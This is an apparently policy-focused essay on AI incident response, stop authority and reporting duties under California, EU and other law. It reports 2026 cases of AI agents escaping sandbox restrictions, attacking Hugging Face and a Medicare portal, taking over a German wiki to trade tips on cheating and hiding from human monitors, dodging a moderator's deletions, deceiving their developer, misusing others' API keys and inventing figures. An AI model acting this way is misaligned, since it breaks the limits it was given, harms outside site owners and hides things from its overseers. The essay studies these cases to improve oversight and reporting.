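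When OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after the finding about Astra, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, thought the pause broadly fitted the existing framework.

The September pause was broader, though it followed a less serious incident. On 20 September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI announced the following week that it had paused training on its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. People at OpenAI had become much more willing to stop since June, when on-call staff let the test continue after agents took administrator rights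 over an internal server.

Staff concerns also led OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Its researchers raised safety problems during internal testing, and the people who could decide followed their advice. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

OpenAI's August post attributes the pause to "we" without naming who made the decision. The chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the slowdown, which fits a framework that gives him the final decision. His defense doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, or whether anyone had asked for one earlier and been refused.

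Leaving the decision to one executive has a weakness, because the executive also has to keep the company competitive. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told The Verge that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI later said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The 2026 pauses show that executives will sometimes accept this disadvantage. But they all came when the industry's incidents were in the news, so it's harder to know what the same people would do about a warning that nobody outside the company had heard of.

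### Authority on paper and in an emergency

Other dangerous industries have had longer to work out who may act in an emergency. American nuclear plants, for example, operate under licences with detailed technical limits. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows the operating company to depart from those limits in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the limits is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y) of the same rule, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first.

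At a nuclear plant, a licensed senior operator working a shift must be in the control room while the reactor is running. In an emergency, that operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions without permission from the plant's owner or a government official. The company must report the departure to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

This authority goes beyond a right to stop the reactor. A normal shutdown is already within the plant's limits, but the rule lets an employee on the night shift break the conditions of the licence. The Commission can trust operators with this because it has examined and licensed each of them. An operator also has something to lose by giving in to a manager who wants to keep the plant running.

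An AI developer could copy much of this arrangement. It could give one position the authority to stop a run, staff that position around the clock, describe the emergency in a sentence and require an explanation within an hour. No regulator licenses AI developers' on-call staff, so the company would have to train and test them itself. In 2025, OpenAI instead gave safety drills lower priority to concentrate on continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, which can include a hole in a sandbox. A drill, by contrast, would show whether the engineer on duty knows she may stop the run and is willing to do so.

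The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen when it is unclear who is in command. On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven people. The rig had an emergency disconnect system that was supposed to seal the well and detach the rig.

The US Coast Guard's investigation found that the rig had two commanders. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. The explosions were clearly an emergency, but command did not pass to the captain at once. He asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect, although he formally didn't need it.

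The disconnect failed when the crew activated it, so a faster order might not have saved the rig. The crew had a better chance earlier that day, when a pressure test to check that the well was sealed gave abnormal readings, but they explained the readings away. The rig owner's policy let any worker halt unsafe work, but it didn't help because the crew had convinced themselves that nothing was wrong.

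OpenAI's staff faced both of these problems in June and July. On 27 June the responders saw no reason to stop the test, much as the drilling crew had accepted the strange pressure readings. The authority to stop it would probably not have changed their minds on its own. They needed a written rule that agents that build a secret message board must be stopped, even during a hacking test. The August paging system calls three teams at once, and its published description doesn't put anyone in charge, so the risk there is more like the confusion between the captain and the manager.

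### When a false stop is worth the cost

The usual argument against giving on-call staff stop authority is that they will stop too much. How much this matters depends on what they are stopping. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a real incident would do while staff wait for an executive, and C the cost of a false stop. Waiting has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It's therefore better to stop when

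p > C / (C + H)

Suppose that a real incident would do $1 million of damage during the wait. All the costs below are invented too.

| Activity | Cost of a false stop | Stop if the chance of a real incident is above |
|---|---|---|
| One test run | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| Large training run, idle for an hour | $200,000 | 17% |
| Public service, offline for an hour | $2 million | 67% |

In the earlier example of a developer with 50,000 runs a day, one in 126 alerts from the most sensitive monitor was real, or 0.8%. That rate is high enough to justify stopping a test run on every alert. One in six alerts from the strictest monitor was real, which is about the break-even point for stopping the training run. Neither rate is nearly high enough to justify shutting down the public service for an hour.

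These results depend heavily on H, the damage the agent could do while staff look for an executive, which nobody knows in advance. If H were $20 million, the threshold for shutting down the public service would fall from 67% to 9%. A monitor that can distinguish a stolen password from an attack on a power grid would therefore help the engineer much more than one that only estimates how likely it is that something is wrong.

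The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for a false stop while a hospital or a rival company may suffer most of the harm from a missed one. A developer that counted only a tenth of the harm in the example would put H at $100,000. Its threshold for stopping a test would rise from 0.5% to nearly 5%, so it would ignore the 0.8% alerts. Legal liability or a rule that requires staff to stop can narrow this gap.

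If an engineer stops a training run by mistake, her colleagues will know within hours, but if she lets a dangerous run continue, the consequences may not surface for weeks, and many other people will have missed the danger too. A company that wants to give her the authority to stop runs has to protect her when she uses it wrongly in good faith. It could publish the number of false stops internally and treat a fall to zero as a warning sign.

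A company can limit the disruption from an unnecessary stop. If a training run regularly saves its progress, pausing it wastes little more than computer time. In a public service, the company could switch off only the model's ability to use tools and leave ordinary conversation running. OpenAI was similarly selective in its research clusters in July.

Safety already costs developers money even when no model or run is stopped. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. It would make little sense for a developer to spend that much on detecting dangerous behaviour, then make the person who receives the alert wait for permission to stop a test run just to save the cost of the run.

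### Matching the authority to the activity

The on-call engineer should be able to stop any test run without asking permission. This works if the alert identifies the run and the engineer has a command that can stop it. If staff can't trace an alert to a particular run, as happened at first on 19 July, the engineer needs the authority to pause all the tests that might have caused it.

Large training runs need a similar rule with a higher threshold. An on-call engineer could be allowed to pause a run for a few hours, and a research or safety leader would then have to decide whether to extend the pause. Most of the cost of a mistaken pause comes from its length, so a time limit protects the company somewhat without slowing the first response. The run should stay paused until the leader decides, because a busy leader might otherwise let the pause lapse.

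Decisions to start or continue a major run are better made by several executives, each with a veto. They have days to read the evidence, and a head of safety who can only advise may lose the argument to a research department with a deadline. This works only if at least one veto-holder doesn't depend on the run's success. Two of the three reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines, the research leader and the chief scientist, may have good reasons to want the run to go ahead.

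The chief executive is best placed to decide on a pause that affects the whole company, like those of August and September, because the decision involves budgets, customers and years of plans that an engineer on a night shift can't weigh. The decision can take a few days if lower-level staff have already stopped the dangerous activity. The board can then check whether the chief executive resumed too early, if it hears about the warnings leadership rejected as well as the ones leadership accepted.

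A public service is the hardest case, because people may depend on it for urgent work and a mistaken shutdown could cause harm. It makes sense to let the on-call engineer cut off tools or internet access immediately, but leave a complete shutdown to an executive who is always reachable. The company should decide in advance how long the engineer must wait for the executive's answer. Half an hour would match the limit OpenAI already uses for its most severe alerts. If the executive hasn't replied by then and the partial stop hasn't contained the problem, the engineer should be allowed to shut the service down.

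## Deciding whether the law requires a report

Once staff have contained an incident, lawyers have to work out whether the company must report it. They check whether the law covers the company and the model, then compare what happened with the law's definition of a reportable incident. In California, the answer depends mainly on how much harm the incident caused. In the EU, much less harm can be enough to require a report, but the law may not apply if the model was still in testing.

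### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event. In the text archived by AGORA, a critical safety incident occurs when:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
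- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to bodily injury, even if only one person is hurt and the injury isn't serious. Financial loss doesn't count in either case. If an agent escaped and wiped a bank's records, the developer would have to report it only if the damage was enormous or the agent had also deceived the developer.

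The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

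Property includes intangible property, so stolen source code could count towards the $1 billion. A fall in the victim's share price doesn't count, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The damage must come from a single incident, so a model that did $200 million of damage in each of ten unrelated attacks might never reach the threshold.

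Lawyers could still argue about how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". The natural reading is that more than 50 people must be dead or seriously injured, or the damage must exceed $1 billion. On a looser reading, a cyberattack that could have done $1 billion of damage would count even if defenders stopped it at $10 million. The state officials who concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold don't seem to have used the looser reading.

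### When a model deceives its developer

Deception is the only one of the four categories that doesn't require any harm. For example, an agent that deletes log entries so that a monitor misses its network scans is using a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring. The developer doesn't have to report this if it happened in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. If it happened in an ordinary coding test, the developer has to decide whether the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

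An agent that hides an attack on a power company reveals much more about its capacity to kill people than one that hides a failed coding exercise. But the act doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a developer that had already rated its model as very dangerous could argue that the deception taught it nothing new. That would be a strange result, because it would give the developers of the most dangerous models the best excuse for not reporting.

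Another problem is that outsiders who see suspicious messages can rarely prove that this category applies. To judge whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, an investigator would want to read its chain of thought, which usually only the developer has.

### California covers unreleased models

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, not only to large ones. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power, even if it never finishes or sells the model.

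Several other provisions confirm that the act covers models used only inside the company. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. Cal OES's reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

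A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, but not when it shares the model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it. A model can therefore cause a reportable incident before its developer has to publish a transparency report for it.

However, the act requires a report only if the incident involves a frontier model. If a smaller model injures someone, the act encourages the developer to report it but doesn't require it. A developer that runs many models therefore has to find out which one caused the incident before it knows whether it must report.

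### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither required anyone to report the incidents of 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes both as similar to California's law.

A model meets New York's computing threshold through its training, not its release, which suggests that an unreleased model can count there too. But the threshold alone doesn't determine how far the reporting duty extends to internal use.

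Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune he thinks the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like the Hugging Face attack or the hijacking of the German wiki (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). His view is a reasonable guide to how the state laws would apply, but similar laws can lead to different results in borderline cases. For example, a statute that requires "serious injury" would exclude some incidents that one requiring "bodily injury" would include.

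### What the EU counts as serious

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the legal class for the most powerful models, to tell the AI Office about serious incidents, and what they are doing about them, without undue delay. Euractiv's French-language article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

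The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI has signed the whole code, and this chapter has applied since August 2025.

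These categories are much broader than California's. A break-in that injures nobody can qualify, as can a serious violation of people's rights or an expensive loss of data. Their weakness is that every category uses the word "serious", which leaves the company to make the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies.

OpenAI seems to have interpreted the reporting requirement narrowly. It notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, which Euractiv considers the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents. It did not file a formal report on RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents targeted in May. Independent researchers reported that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw there. OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a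 flaw. If OpenAI is right, there was probably nothing serious to report. If the researchers are right, it is less clear whether the law required a report, because a failed attack is a near miss and the harm-based categories don't cover near misses.

### Does the EU law apply to a model in testing?

The AI Act's exemption for testing may matter more than the definition. Apollo Research quotes Article 2(8), under which the act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI itself was running the agents involved in the three best-known incidents of 2026, and at least two of those incidents arose during tests or training.

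Apollo Research argues that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company. On this reading, training a model and testing it for the first time are exempt, but the act can apply once employees start using the model for ordinary work. A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exemption might cover a model that designs experiments, but probably not one that helps the company's accountants.

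The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* interprets Article 55 more narrowly, so that the reporting duty begins only when the developer puts the model on the market. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it had never released. Under this interpretation, an EU developer could avoid the duty for as long as it used a model only internally, even if thousands of its employees used it.

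European commentators have disagreed about the Hugging Face attack for this reason. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it likely falls outside the reporting rules because the act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is already on the market in Europe, so its provider must secure it and report serious incidents.

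DIGITAL SME's argument seems more practical because a regulator can use it without deciding what the exemption covers. Its weakness is that the released model may have played only a small part in the incident. OpenAI could accept that GPT-5.6 Sol was covered and still argue that the unreleased model was the cause.

The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear what this means when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. A developer could argue that this was not real-world testing because it never intended to test anything on Hugging Face's servers. But if that argument succeeded, the law would oddly apply to a developer that carefully tested an agent on live servers with the owner's permission, and not to one whose agent reached the same servers through a hole in its sandbox.

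The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays a claim, which she could not independently confirm, that the Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests don't show that the Office has rejected the testing exemption, because both companies also sell models that the act clearly covers.

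### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, in the spring of 2026. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found this in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Other outlets report more than 15,000 edits, and The Next Web reports about 18,000 posts.

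The agents that Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* appeared to be working on a test of web research and had supposedly controlled access to the internet. They found that they could edit public wikis and used this to share links, answers and hints with later agents. This did not require breaking out of a sandbox, as the attack on Hugging Face did, or breaking into DseWiki, which anyone may edit.

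Some messages were more worrying than shared answers. Agents exchanged tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. They also discussed Tor, software that hides where internet traffic comes from.

In June a moderator began deleting the agents' pages. On 19 June one agent noted that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and directed the others to a backup page whose name began with three Zs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays Reuters' report. A moderator working in that order would reach the backup page last.

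The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also found visits to the wiki by people linked to OpenAI. In Nolan's account, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after those visits, which would mean someone at the company knew by early July. Outlook Business places the visits after the activity, which would fit a later discovery.

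On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). Two anonymous people supported this claim. Reuters also reported that some employees wanted to investigate more closely but met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*.

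OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said it could not respond properly to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to share the report before publication. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* points out that this explanation doesn't address the claim that OpenAI already knew about the incident.

The next day OpenAI acknowledged the incident on X. It had treated the wiki as an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, whereas its response to Hugging Face had followed a traditional procedure for security incidents. It argued that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment and promised its own framework within weeks. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

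The agents stole information from Hugging Face, while on DseWiki they mostly left thousands of unwanted pages on a site that few people used. The DseWiki incident looked to OpenAI like a research finding about how agents behave when they can talk to each other. A research team can study such a finding for months and publish it when the analysis is ready.

An event that a company calls misalignment can still fall under the reporting laws. California's deception category describes misalignment, and the EU's categories depend on what happened, not on which team investigated it. If a company sends misalignment cases only to researchers, it may never compare them with the legal definitions. The researchers would also have little reason to look for the people whose website the agents had taken over.

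Press reports conflict about whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. The Next Web and other outlets reported on 7 September that the European Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report about it. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. According to Swissinfo, a Commission spokesman said the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI and was examining it. He was answering questions about the wiki, but he could have been referring to the report on Hugging Face, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever filed one about the wiki.

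Fortune (2026) reported that within days, the researchers found the same kind of activity by OpenAI's agents on 12 more websites, some of it before or after the period covered in the original report.

### Three incidents under each law

The table compares three incidents with each law's definition as if the law had been in force and applied where the incident happened. The last column considers whether the EU's testing exemption might remove the duty to report.

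| Incident | California | New York and Illinois | EU definition | EU testing exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably no, but the deception category is arguable | Probably no | Yes, a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful: one model was on the market, the other wasn't |
| German wiki | Probably no, but the deception category is arguable | Probably no | Doubtful: little measurable harm | Doubtful: a test that spread to a live website |
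| Medicare portal | No | Probably no | Probably yes, a cybersecurity breach | Doubtful: depends on what the agent was being used for |

None of the three incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply in California. The entries for New York and Illinois are based on the assumption that those states' definitions work much like California's.

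The case for reporting the Hugging Face incident in California is stronger than the officials' answer suggests. The agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one kind of conduct. But the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, and evading a security check is not necessarily deception. It is unclear whether a real attack by hundreds of cooperating agents demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of something far worse, but a cautious developer would have reported it.

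The wiki fits the deception category better in one way, because agents were explicitly advising each other on how to hide from human monitors. It is harder to argue that this raised the risk of a catastrophe, since they were mostly hiding that they were cheating on research questions. The researchers who found the messages didn't have the agents' chain of thought, which they thought would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives. OpenAI could have checked the chain of thought, and the result might change the entry in the table.

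Under the EU definition, the main question about the wiki is whether anyone suffered serious harm. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description, citing its own analysis. If agents had succeeded in exploiting a flaw in the site, the event would look more like a cybersecurity breach. If they only edited pages that anyone could edit, The Next Web is probably right that the case doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

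The Medicare case best illustrates California's high threshold. An agent hacked a government portal, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. Even if it had copied every patient's records, California's definition would not cover the breach unless someone was injured or the loss exceeded $1 billion. In the EU, a theft of health records would also count as harm to people's rights if it was serious.

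Whether the EU exemption covers the Medicare agent depends on why OpenAI was running it. If an employee had asked it to research medical spending for actual use, the act would apply under Apollo Research's reading. If the task was meant to train or test the model, OpenAI could claim the exemption, though it would face the same objection about real-world systems as in the Hugging Face case.

### How low should the threshold be?

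California's legislators considered a lower threshold but narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm, to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and Anthropic supported the bill.

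The narrower definition fits poorly with the act's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted timely reports so that authorities would know about "ongoing and emerging risks" and could respond when models developed dangerous capabilities. Only the deception category can warn the state before any harm occurs, and its conditions are hard to meet.

After the attacks of 2026, advocates of stricter regulation called for a threshold that would cover them, and Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for a wider definition. If the law had required a report whenever agents reached the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to file one in late May, well before the attack.

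A report in May might not have led any government to act. Cal OES can't order a halt under the reporting section, and the AI Office had no power to enforce its rules until August. But a report might have helped inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and the leaders of incident response would have been much more likely to hear about the message board. This assumes that the team that saw the problem recognised it as reportable and told someone, which a lower threshold doesn't guarantee.

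The usual objection to a low reporting threshold is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. In an invented example, five developers each find 1,000 cases of misalignment a year. In 20 of each developer's cases, an agent enters someone else's computer system without permission, and none of the cases injures anyone. If a regulator needs two working days to review a report, its workload depends almost entirely on how the law defines a reportable incident. Reviewing every case would take 10,000 working days a year, reviewing only the cases of unauthorized entry would take 200, and reviewing only cases that injured someone would take none.

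| What developers must report | Reports per year | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every case of misalignment | 5,000 | about 45 |
| Unauthorised entry into an outsider's system | 100 | about 1 |
| Only cases that injure someone | 0 | 0 |

So the objection is strong against a duty to report all misalignment but weak against a duty to report only incidents that affect outsiders' systems. The figures also depend on how developers group events. If each of the 3,103 agents on the German wiki counted as a separate incident, the episode would take more than 6,000 days to review. A workable rule would let a developer file one report for all agents that do the same thing on the same site.

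OpenAI has set itself a low threshold for reporting. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can flag a case, but the safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

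Two of the six reports show how much cases of misalignment can differ. In one, a user asked about the size of lakes and wanted a source. The model had worked out the answer itself, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user. In the other, a model looking for a company's earnings searched for exposed API keys, the codes that give software access to an online service, and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. A regulator would gain little from hearing about the first case. But the keys in the second case belonged to someone else, who would probably want to know they had been used.

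OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI would have treated the Hugging Face incident as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The public might therefore read about a made-up citation in about a week but wait months to hear about an attack on another company. The good reasons for investigating complex cases carefully before publishing don't apply to a short, confidential notice to a regulator.

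The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI can change it at any time. Johnston would prefer to expand the existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident whichever company is responsible. A voluntary framework is most useful for minor cases, where a company loses little by being open. It is least reliable when an incident could lead to a lawsuit, because the company then has the strongest reason to decide that the case needs more investigation.

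A legal trigger would work best if it depended on facts that an engineer can check quickly, such as whether an agent entered an outsider's system without permission or got around a restriction on internet access. Staff can usually answer these questions from the logs, while applying terms like "serious harm" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" takes a lawyer and a lot of guesswork. The developer could send a short notice for each of these events and only a count of less serious misalignment incidents. In California, the counts could go in the risk summaries that large developers already send Cal OES every three months.

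## Who decides to notify, and what staff can do when overruled

Even when the law doesn't require a report, a developer can choose to warn a regulator, the police or the people at risk. Staff, lawyers and executives may disagree about whether to do so, and those who know the evidence best may not make the final decision.

Suppose an AI agent copies patient files from a hospital overnight. The safety staff who read its logs will worry most about what happens if nobody warns the hospital. Security engineers may want to fix the weakness first, because an early announcement could help other attackers. Lawyers check whether the company must report, whether it may share the data, and how a notice would look in a lawsuit. The public affairs team expects calls from journalists and ministers. Executives hear all these concerns and also think about customers, investors and competitors.

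By then, the executives are probably working from a summary. A lawyer can describe the risk of a lawsuit quite precisely, while the safety staff can only say that someone might get hurt.

At OpenAI, the investigations team and the legal department both report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). One executive can therefore settle a dispute between investigators who found a danger and lawyers who advise on the legal risk of disclosing it.

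### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The other two were Van Rootselaar's mother and 11-year-old half-brother. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

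OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed the outline of the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. When her name became public after the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

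About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed telling Canadian police about gun violence scenarios that Van Rootselaar had described over several days, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* relays that some employees urged leaders to warn the police.

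Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning she believes it but doesn't know it first-hand.

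Kwon told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that political or public relations factors had played a part. In NPR's account, he doesn't say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered a referral and decided against one. The evidence that staff disagreed comes from press reports and the lawsuits. No public evidence yet shows that the global affairs team made the decision.

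### The argument for not calling the police

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority of its hundreds of millions of users. People write about shootings because they are working on a novel, playing a game, or frightened by their own thoughts. A mistaken referral could send armed police to the home of someone in a mental health crisis and might leave them with a police record.

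Frequent referrals could also make people less safe. Someone who expects ChatGPT to call the police may stop confiding in it, and then it can't direct them to a helpline. A company that readily gives conversations to Canadian police may also find it harder to refuse a government that wants to punish its critics.

OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Journal's reporting. Some staff argued at a meeting for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

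The rule for when to refer someone is similar to the one for stopping a run, except that the police may fail to prevent an attack. Let p be the chance that the user will attack someone, H the harm of the attack, q the chance that a referral prevents it, and C the harm of a mistaken referral. It's better to refer the user when

p > C / (C + qH)

Suppose reviewers are worried about 200 users a year, and three of those users will attack someone, so the probability p that any one of them will attack is 1.5%. If the company refers all 200, police will investigate 197 people who would not have attacked anyone. Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary police visit, and police prevent one in ten of the attacks they are warned about. The threshold for referral is then about 0.1%, and p is above it, so the company should refer all 200.

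But a mistaken referral may do harm well beyond the police visit. If each one also scares many troubled users away from seeking help, and C is 100 times as large, the threshold rises to about 9%. The company should then refer none of the 200 unless it can find out more about them. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of C. A company that wants to defend a high threshold should at least try to measure whether referrals scare people away.

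The word "imminent" was a weakness in OpenAI's threshold. The attack was eight months away when staff reviewed the account, so they may have been right that it wasn't imminent, but Van Rootselaar was still dangerous. Police could have compared her messages with records that OpenAI didn't have, such as earlier calls to her home or information about guns there.

Banning her also made her harder to monitor. OpenAI could no longer see what she did on the account it knew to be dangerous, did not detect her other account, and did not tell the police about either. A ban reduces the chance that ChatGPT will help with an attack but doesn't stop the user from carrying one out.

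The privacy argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own agent. If an agent has broken into a hospital's network, the company mainly has to reveal its own mistake, and it can tell the hospital without handing over any customer's private conversations.

### How OpenAI changed its threshold

By 26 February 2026, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can consider the risk imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

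That admission weakens the claim that privacy required silence in this case. But OpenAI changed the criteria, so the admission doesn't show that the original reviewers misapplied the old threshold.

O'Leary also wrote that work with experts on the criteria had begun several months earlier, and so before the shooting. If OpenAI had reopened old cases as soon as it relaxed the criteria, it might have found Van Rootselaar's account in time, although O'Leary didn't say when the criteria changed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon later asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon then said that OpenAI would do so, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

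OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. A direct contact saves time once someone has decided to refer a user. No promise in the letter gives an overruled reviewer a way to challenge a decision.

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

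### Where the lawsuits stand

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

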